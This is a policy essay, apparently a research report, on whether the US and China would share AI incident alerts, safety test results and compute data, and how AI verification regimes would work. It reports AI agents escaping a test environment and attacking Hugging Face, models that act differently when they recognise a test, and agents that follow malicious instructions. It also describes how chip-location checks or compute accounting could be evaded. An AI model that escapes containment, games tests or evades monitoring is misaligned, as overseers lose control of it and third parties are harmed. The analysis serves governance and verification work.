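An American case shows how much a single alert could reveal. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If the channel had existed, a full report would have revealed both a strength and a weakness to Beijing, because OpenAI had agents able to do this but had failed to contain them in its test environment. Hugging Face's chief executive later told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight the attack, so the team used an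 open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

A Chinese lab might also want to hide where it gets its computing power. If its AI agents escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia and broke into an American bank, the bank would need the network addresses the agents were using to block them. But those addresses could also lead American export officials to the data centre and to the company that supplied its chips.

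| Item in an alert | How it helps the other country | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that the event was an accident | May prevent retaliation | Almost nothing |
| Network addresses the agents are using | Defenders can block them | A rented data centre and its chip supplier |
| What the agents can do | Defenders can prepare | The strength of an unreleased model |
| How the agents escaped | Other labs can avoid the same mistake | Poor security at the lab |
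| The software flaw they used | The software's maker can repair it | A way to attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair |

The assurance is a statement of intentions, the kind of transparency that China prefers. It is also the easiest item to fake, since a government that had launched an attack might also call it an accident. Suppose the American side thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely and expects Beijing to claim an accident either way. The claim then leaves the probability of an accident at 50%. Suppose Beijing also provides technical records, which it could always supply after an accident but could fake convincingly only one time in five after an attack. The probability of an accident then rises to 83%. China may therefore prefer to withhold the details that would make an alert believable.

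Reporting some incidents would expose less. If AI agents have already crossed a border, their victims can see the network addresses involved and at least some of what the agents can do, so an alert gives away little and may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But reporting an accident that stayed inside a lab would reveal a model that the rival knew nothing about, when the rival faced no immediate danger that might justify the disclosure.

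Silence wouldn't reveal much either. In Grossman's example, buyers could infer from a seller's silence that the box was empty, because they knew he had counted the apples. But an American official can't tell from Beijing's silence whether it is hiding an accident or has had none, so a government that breaks its promise to report accidents may never face consequences.

Beijing may not know either. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand frontier models, but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also treats the absence of private companies as an important gap in the plan. Open weights widen the gap between expertise and authority. If someone in Brazil runs a Chinese model that gets out of control, its developer in Beijing may learn of the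 accident from the news.

Lim and Kok also write that earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have not always worked. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, told them that the new channel needs named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. He thinks its advantage is that the two governments don't have to trust each other first, only recognise that both are vulnerable.

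Neither government is likely to have used the channel by mid-November 2026. Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were setting up, and neither had said who would answer. If they do use it, outsiders may not find out, because a private warning is often more useful in a crisis than a public one.

Kyle Chan, the China specialist whose testimony on compute was cited earlier, proposed a smaller first step at an October event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think-tank. Under his idea of "selective sharing", the two sides would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Discussing public cases would reveal nothing new, but it would let officials find out whether they mean the same thing by a serious incident before they have to decide in a hurry.

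### Policy transparency and the nuclear formula

China has promised transparency about military AI, but in a narrow sense. Early in 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, but China and the United States did not. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, nevertheless promised that China would avoid an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

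A government can be transparent about policy by publishing a rule that an officer must approve every strike, without disclosing how many of its drones choose their own routes or how often their software mistakes a bus for a tank. In its November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said that on nuclear weapons it preferred openness about intentions. Li's promise extends that preference to military AI.

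The reasons China gave for staying out of the declaration are less clear, because the fullest account comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily. Jin wrote that China objected to vague terms such as "responsible use", that the declaration did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that started early, and that China needed room to develop military AI while it caught up. He added that military AI involves secrets, which make any rule hard to verify.

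Jin also accused the United States of staying out to preserve its "strategic ambiguity" and escape constraints on transparency. His accusation complicates the argument that ambiguity protects the weaker side. If the leader in military AI also wants to keep its capabilities vague, as Jin believes, a disclosure rule wouldn't simply favour the stronger side.

China offers a pledge about how it will use nuclear weapons in place of numbers, and this formula recurs in its statements on AI. There it pledges that humans will stay in control, which Xi repeated in Shanghai in July, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

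The AI pledge is less definite, though. It is clear what would break a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but "human control" could mean that a commander studies each target for an hour or that an officer approves a list from a computer every ten seconds. Outsiders can't tell which without learning how the system works, and that would require some transparency about capabilities.

Xi's Shanghai speech comes closer to practical measures. Xiao quotes him as urging countries to set up laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Such systems would give a government the facts it needs to report an incident. But in the passages she quotes, Xi does not ask countries to share what they find, so China could follow his advice without disclosing anything to the United States.

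### What Chinese scholars would share

Chinese scholars have been more specific than their government. Tsinghua's centre and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. In June 2026, members of the Tsinghua team published their conclusions in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The papers draw on those talks, but the American participants did not write them.

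Sun, who deals most directly with transparency, considers nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities so sensitive that mutual transparency about them will be "difficult to achieve in the near term". He therefore recommends that on military matters the two governments build on principles they already share and not rush into technical cooperation. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control of nuclear weapons, or extend it to other strategic systems.

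One of his proposals is more detailed. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants both sides to divide nuclear operations into steps and identify the risk that AI brings to each. They could do this with an imaginary arsenal and reveal very little. Doing it with their real systems would show a rival where to interfere with communications or deceive a sensor, so the sensitivity that Sun describes would be an obstacle.

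The scholars would go further outside military matters. In the same collection, Xiao supports joint discussions of how to evaluate AI and test its safety. In her August article, she proposes a regular technical working group on testing before release, incident reporting and responsible publication. She also wants places where researchers can compare methods without risking trouble over future travel. She thinks the main obstacles are political, because unofficial expert groups already discuss many of these subjects.

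*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the view of Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, that both countries should exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming techniques, which testers use to try to make a model misbehave. She attached a condition, writing that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States alone had defined. She was objecting to one-sided disclosure, much as Luo Yuan did when he complained about military transparency in 2007, though she did not ask Washington to go first.

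None of this commits Beijing. Xiao complained in August that her government had not publicly stated a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left Americans to suggest most of the topics. The next table therefore separates official agreements from one side's hopes and from scholars' suggestions.

| Kind of information | Both governments have affirmed | One government has said | Chinese scholars suggest |
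|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Human control over nuclear use; a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | China promises "policy transparency" on military AI; Bessent reports agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Extending human control to other strategic weapons |
| Incidents | A communication channel | Bessent wants quick notice of serious incidents | Named contacts and agreed classes of incident |
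| Safety methods | Nothing specific | Bessent expects an exchange on testing before release | A joint technical working group |
| Test results | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Capabilities | Nothing | Nothing | Sun thinks transparency about strategic capabilities too difficult for now |

China has offered little on safety methods and nothing on test results. Sharing a method can be quite safe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke at the same Brookings event as Chan, gave the example of testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. A Chinese lab could explain how it detects this behaviour without saying how often its own models show it. Disclosing the results would expose a fault that competitors could advertise and, in some cases, a weakness that attackers could use.

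Even sharing methods can be risky. A test of whether a model can design a dangerous virus contains questions that might guide someone trying to build one. A lab that shares a very hard test of hacking ability also hints at how good its own models have become, because there is little reason to write a test that every model fails.

China gains little by withholding test results for its published models, because CAISI can run the tests itself. An official exchange would add the most information about unreleased models, and American companies probably have more of those. If both governments had to share results before release, the stronger side might have to disclose more than the weaker one. In his November speech, Bessent spoke of exchanging practices for testing unreleased models, not of sharing the results.

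## Does the compute shortage make China more or less willing to accept verification?

China's shortage of compute gives it a reason to want limits on the largest AI training runs, but also a reason to refuse the inspections that would show whether both sides were keeping to them. Which reason is stronger depends on what an agreement would limit, what inspectors would see and whether China would get something in return, such as chips. Neither government has publicly proposed AI inspections, so the evidence comes mostly from draft treaties, theoretical models and reactions to other people's proposals.

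### Why China might be more willing

A limit on the size of training runs would stop the leader first. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would have ruled out OpenAI's GPT-5, which used about 6 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's rough estimate, but Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2 Thinking with less than half the operations allowed under the cap.

The cap could also be much lower. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Kimi K2 Thinking used four times the 10²⁴ limit, so Chinese labs would have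 to stop such runs too. But the United States would give up more, and they list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

Extra compute would still be useful under such a cap. A country with ten times as many chips could carry out ten times as many permitted runs and operate ten times as many copies of the finished models. The draft treaty partly addresses this by also restricting research into better training methods.

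China, which is behind in AI, would probably learn more from mutual inspection than the United States would, because Chinese labs already publish much of what American labs keep secret. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. These assumptions imply that about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Nobody has measured the real share, but if it is close to that, access to American methods would be very valuable to China.

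A country that expects to lose a race may also have less reason to keep racing. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care most about spreading AI through the economy, halting frontier development would do China fairly little harm, because its factories and hospitals could go on using existing models. But an agreement that kept China in second place would leave it no better off in the race than losing would, so China would have to value the agreement for something else, such as a lower risk of disaster.

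Chips could be that something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, suggests that governments could relax bans on selling chips to whole countries if they could verify how buyers used the chips. China's shortage would then make it more willing to accept inspection, because it would gain the most from exchanging inspection for chips.

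Washington's January 2026 rule on Nvidia chips was a small version of this exchange. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the rule's conditions, such as sending the chips through the United States for testing, increased Chinese fears that Americans would tamper with them or install backdoors (hidden means of access). Access to chips may therefore not be enough to persuade China to accept verification if it distrusts them.

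### Two readings of China's support for AI governance

Dodge and Hochberg also start from China's weakness, but they advise denying it chips and not negotiating. In their July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think-tank, they argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in models and hardware. They say that slowing everyone else down while speeding itself up would be China's "net advantage". They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They also consider inspection nearly impossible, because a model can switch from legal work to writing fraudulent emails without any visible change in the equipment.

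Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's incentives is plausible. Their prediction that it would cheat rests mainly on China's record with trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, which are weaker evidence about an AI agreement with different inspections. Their remedy, a chip embargo, also depends on tracking chips, since officials can't keep chips from China without knowing where they go. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that even a leaky embargo slows China, while China might get ahead by cheating on a treaty. That is a fair point, but it is as much a reason to improve tracking as to reject a treaty.

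MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements that was published in the same month, offers the hopeful reading. It quotes Xi Jinping as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. The leaders of China's AI safety institute include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people.

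These statements show that senior Chinese figures will talk publicly about losing control of AI, which makes it harder to dismiss the subject as an American concern. But none of the statements includes an offer to admit foreign inspectors or declare how many chips China has. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs, just as opponents of arms control have reason to look for discouraging ones.

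Speeches can't show which reading is right, because a government that only wanted to slow its rival would give the same ones. An offer to open Chinese data centres would be better evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would have a lot to lose by making it. Dodge and Hochberg would also have trouble explaining such an offer.

### Why China might be less willing

Before inspectors can check a limit on training, they need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find them through compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Their proposal would ban keeping a group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored building.

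An honest Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips, and inspectors could use it to trace the suppliers. The export controls in the draft agreement are aimed mainly at countries that stay out, so China might escape them by joining. But if the agreement collapsed after a year, Washington would still have the declaration.

Some former American officials defend talks as a way to learn about Chinese weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She warned that without it they would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was trying to persuade Americans that talks serve their interests, and she no longer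 speaks for the government. Still, her remarks give Chinese officials who already suspect American requests for transparency more reason to do so.

China could also worry that a pause would leave it permanently behind. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. It added that such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Beijing could see this as a plan to get far ahead first and then negotiate a halt.

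China's reaction to a later proposal supports this interpretation. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of how Beijing views restraint combined with export controls, but it is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer without them.

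Chinese academics had raised similar doubts about Anthropic's call for a conditional pause in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reported the view that a pause would raise barriers to new competitors and extend Anthropic's advantage. It also pointed out that companies could claim to slow down while continuing in secret, and that eight American technology firms had agreed to put advanced AI on classified military networks. So China has reason to doubt that it would see all AI development in the United States, even if it opened its own data centres to inspection.

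Gan's model shows how an unequal position can weaken a pause. Both countries stop improving their AI models, so the gap between them stays fixed. But both keep accumulating chips, so the later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

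As this time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive to deter cheating. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement for one of the countries. In Gan's main example, where both countries would have equal control over AI after an open race, this happens after 18.9 months. If the leader would have 60% of the control, it happens after only 2.9 months, because the follower has a smaller stake in the future that the pause protects. It therefore gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat.

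These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values each country places on survival and control. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the damage a rival could do with what it learns, which Chinese writers have complained about for decades. Including that damage would make an agreement harder to sustain.

### Why the United States might refuse

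The United States has its own reasons to refuse to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. President Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake American AI, and has repeatedly said that the country that leads "wins". In September 2026 Roytburg described American and Chinese officials discussing guardrails even as Trump publicly rejected them.

American companies also have more to lose if their methods leak. Baker and colleagues count model weights, algorithms and users' data among the industry's most sensitive information. China could sometimes replace a chip supplier it had revealed, but an American lab that revealed a better way to train models could not undo the disclosure.

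In a simplified version of Gan's model, if the leader stops and the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a leak that made ideas spread 10% faster would shorten that time by about 17 days. A leak that doubled the speed would shorten it much more. This calculation again depends on Gan's assumption that the follower gets most of its progress from the leader.

Some proposals would deliberately share research methods that American companies now keep secret. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its creators present as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan summarises the plan, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research becomes transparent. American labs would keep their advantage in compute but lose much of the advantage they get from secret methods. China would gain access to those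 methods but reveal its shortage of chips.

American reluctance also makes it hard to tell how willing China is. While Washington rejects binding limits, Beijing can support them in speeches without having to admit inspectors. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, describes critics who expect Beijing to use talks as cover for objections to export controls. The contributor concedes that the critics may be right, but thinks a limited agreement is possible on a shared danger such as biological weapons.

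### What each side would learn from five kinds of disclosure

The same rules can burden the two countries unequally. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists unequal burdens and the trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of checking AI agreements. The table gives a rough judgement of how the burdens would fall on each country.

| Disclosure | What the United States would learn | What China would learn | Who probably reveals more |
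|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Faults in Chinese models, and sometimes a rented data centre | Faults and abilities of more advanced models | United States, unless a notice exposes a Chinese supplier |
| Results of safety tests | Mostly the results for unreleased models | Results for closed models that China can't test fully | United States |
| Declared training runs | How much compute a Chinese lab can concentrate | How quickly American labs are increasing their runs | Roughly equal |
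| Total chip stocks | The size of the shortage and, if inspectors check the total, signs of smuggling | Details behind a large total that is already roughly known | China |
| On-site inspection | Hardware, its faults and possible suppliers | Data-centre design and perhaps training methods | Depends on what inspectors may see |

Incident notices are probably the easiest measure for China to accept. Both governments promised a channel for them in late September 2026, after Washington proposed one, but neither has said how much detail a notice must contain.

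The exchange of safety results would probably favour China, since American officials can already test its published models themselves. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) complains mainly that the US government does too little of this testing. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models, all late, and Remler wanted such assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. He also cited a finding, made without China's help, that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

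China can't examine a closed American model in the same way. Chinese officials sought access to Mythos Preview without success, according to ChinaFile. They could learn from such a model's results what they might have to defend against, without having to reveal any chips. But it is unclear which officials would exchange the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that China has a similar problem.

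Declaring the details of a training run can reveal how many chips a lab used. Suppose a lab says that a run took 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do. The lab must have used about 3,200 chips. A lab could conceal this number by declaring only that its run stayed below an agreed limit, but inspectors would then need some other way to check the claim.

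A total chip count is the hardest disclosure for China because inspectors would compare the declared stock with factory output and legal imports, and any excess would point to smuggling. China might still publish a total, since it already publishes figures for national computing power, but refuse to let anyone verify it.

Either country could lose more from on-site inspection, depending on what inspectors were allowed to see. If they only counted chips, China would reveal more that Washington could exploit. If they could also read training code, the United States would probably reveal more. Negotiators could try to balance the burden by pairing disclosures, such as American test results and Chinese chip counts, but each government would then be revealing what it most wants to protect.

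### Checking compliance without revealing too much

Recent verification designs are meant to let inspectors confirm that a lab followed the rules while keeping its models and methods hidden from rivals. Baker and colleagues say inspectors need to confirm four things: that the lab did the work it declared, that its models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

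Researchers have proposed six largely independent ways to catch violations. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Using several methods makes cheating harder because a government would have to defeat all of them.

A lab could keep a record of each training run, including its code and data. Inspectors would then repeat selected parts of the run on a small group of computers that both governments have secured. If the results match, the record is probably genuine. Inspectors could also use power meters to estimate how much work the whole data centre did and calculate roughly how much computing time remains unexplained.

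Even a small unexplained share of a data centre's computing can be enough for a secret run above the maximum in the MIRI draft. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors account for 97% of these, the remaining 3% is enough for a secret run of about 9 × 10²³ operations, just below the maximum. If they account for only 95%, a secret run could exceed it.

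A country with a million such chips would have to account for all but about 0.03% of its computing to rule out the same violation. The country with more compute can therefore hide a larger run within the same percentage margin of error. This gives China a reason to want very precise checks on American data centres, even though it would dislike similar checks on its own.

The designs address Chinese worries unevenly.

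| Method | What it can protect | Chinese worry that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Code, training data and weights | Inspectors can see the hardware and look for its suppliers |
| Chips report their approximate location | The exact address | American-designed chips might contain backdoors |
| Inspectors repeat samples of work on secured computers | Models and training data | The secured computers might leak |
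| Devices record traffic between chips | The content, if the analysis stays confidential | Foreign equipment sits inside Chinese data centres |
| Meters measure power use | Code, training data and weights | The readings help a rival estimate compute |
| Secured hardware runs agreed tests on a model | Weights and test questions | The results may expose faults |
| Staff give interviews or report violations | Computer systems stay closed to inspectors | Foreign intelligence services might recruit the staff |

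*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how servers in known places could check roughly where a chip is. They send it messages and time its replies. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers can place it in northern China without identifying the building.

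The chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. Existing chips may also need an extra processor. The Chinese and American governments would each worry about a processor made in the other's country, so both would have to examine the design and the finished hardware.

Another proposal limits how quickly a group of chips can exchange data with anything outside it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but slow external ones. The group could run models that answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a huge training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. This would suit a government that mainly wants to spread existing models through the economy.

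A limit of 128 chips would still be harder on China if the rule treated all chips alike. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, and Huawei makes up for this by connecting thousands of them. China would probably ask for a limit based on total computing power instead. The United States might refuse, because its export controls are meant to preserve its advantage in chips.

No verification design can hide how many chips a country has while also proving that none are missing. Better technology also cannot settle whether a pause would keep China behind or whether Washington would lift its export controls. The governments would have to negotiate those political terms separately.

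Most verification technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart expected the vast majority of their methods to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues warned that governments could probably get around the chip-based and device-based checks until engineers made substantial progress. Physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, but an early agreement would then require the kind of intrusive inspection that China has most reason to refuse.

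Hidden data centres are another weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites only one analysis for its estimate that outsiders could detect a facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s. Nobody has established the smallest facility that could be found. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's maximum in about three days. The survey also does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems could stop an agreement before technical ones do.

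### How the answer could change

If China closed the compute gap, it would probably be more willing to declare its total stock of compute, because it would have less of a shortage to expose and a pause would no longer lock in a large disadvantage. But it would also gain less from limiting American training runs, and it might have more methods of its own to protect. Greater strength may not make China more open, since it has grown much stronger without disclosing how many nuclear warheads it has.

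The United States would also need more intrusive checks in that case. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's main estimate of the cost, no agreement would be possible. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could at least begin one. So China might be more willing to give a total just as Washington started asking for much more. The evidence is moderate on the direction of China's incentives but weak on what China would do.

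If the compute gap widened, China would have more reason to propose limits on large training runs and less reason to reveal its chip supplies. Beijing would most likely support a cap but resist the inspections needed to enforce it. An offer of chips in return for inspections could change this, because extra compute would be worth more to China than before. But the United States would have less reason to make that offer, since with a larger lead it might decide it didn't need an agreement.

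Beijing's objection to the proposal in Amodei's essay, which called for restraint while keeping China's access to chips restricted, supports part of this prediction. No comparable case has tested whether Beijing would accept inspection in exchange for chips. The prediction that China would resist revealing suppliers is fairly firm, but the prediction about what it would accept in a bargain is speculative.

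If both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than losing to each other, both would probably accept more inspection, because exposing a chip supplier or a training method would seem minor compared with a disaster that neither could survive. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to quick international cooperation. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect.

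The effect of fear depends on what officials are afraid of, though. A Chinese official who fears that AI will escape human control has a reason to limit it everywhere, but one who fears an American attack with a model like Mythos may want a Chinese equivalent. ChinaFile describes both worry about China's defences and new urgency there to develop offensive tools.

Even a very strong fear of disaster would not guarantee that an agreement works. If a race were likely to end in catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating might prefer to stay paused than to start racing again, so the rival could expect to cheat without a response. In a version of Gan's model where an open race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating at first. After about six months, safety research has made a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement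 can then last only until about the tenth month, unless the countries improve its terms or make monitoring cheaper.

China's public warnings about losing control of AI make it plausible that Beijing would be more willing to accept verification, and the reasoning behind this is strong. But the warnings have not yet led Beijing to offer inspections, and neither China nor the United States has shown that it fears an AI disaster more than it fears the other's success.
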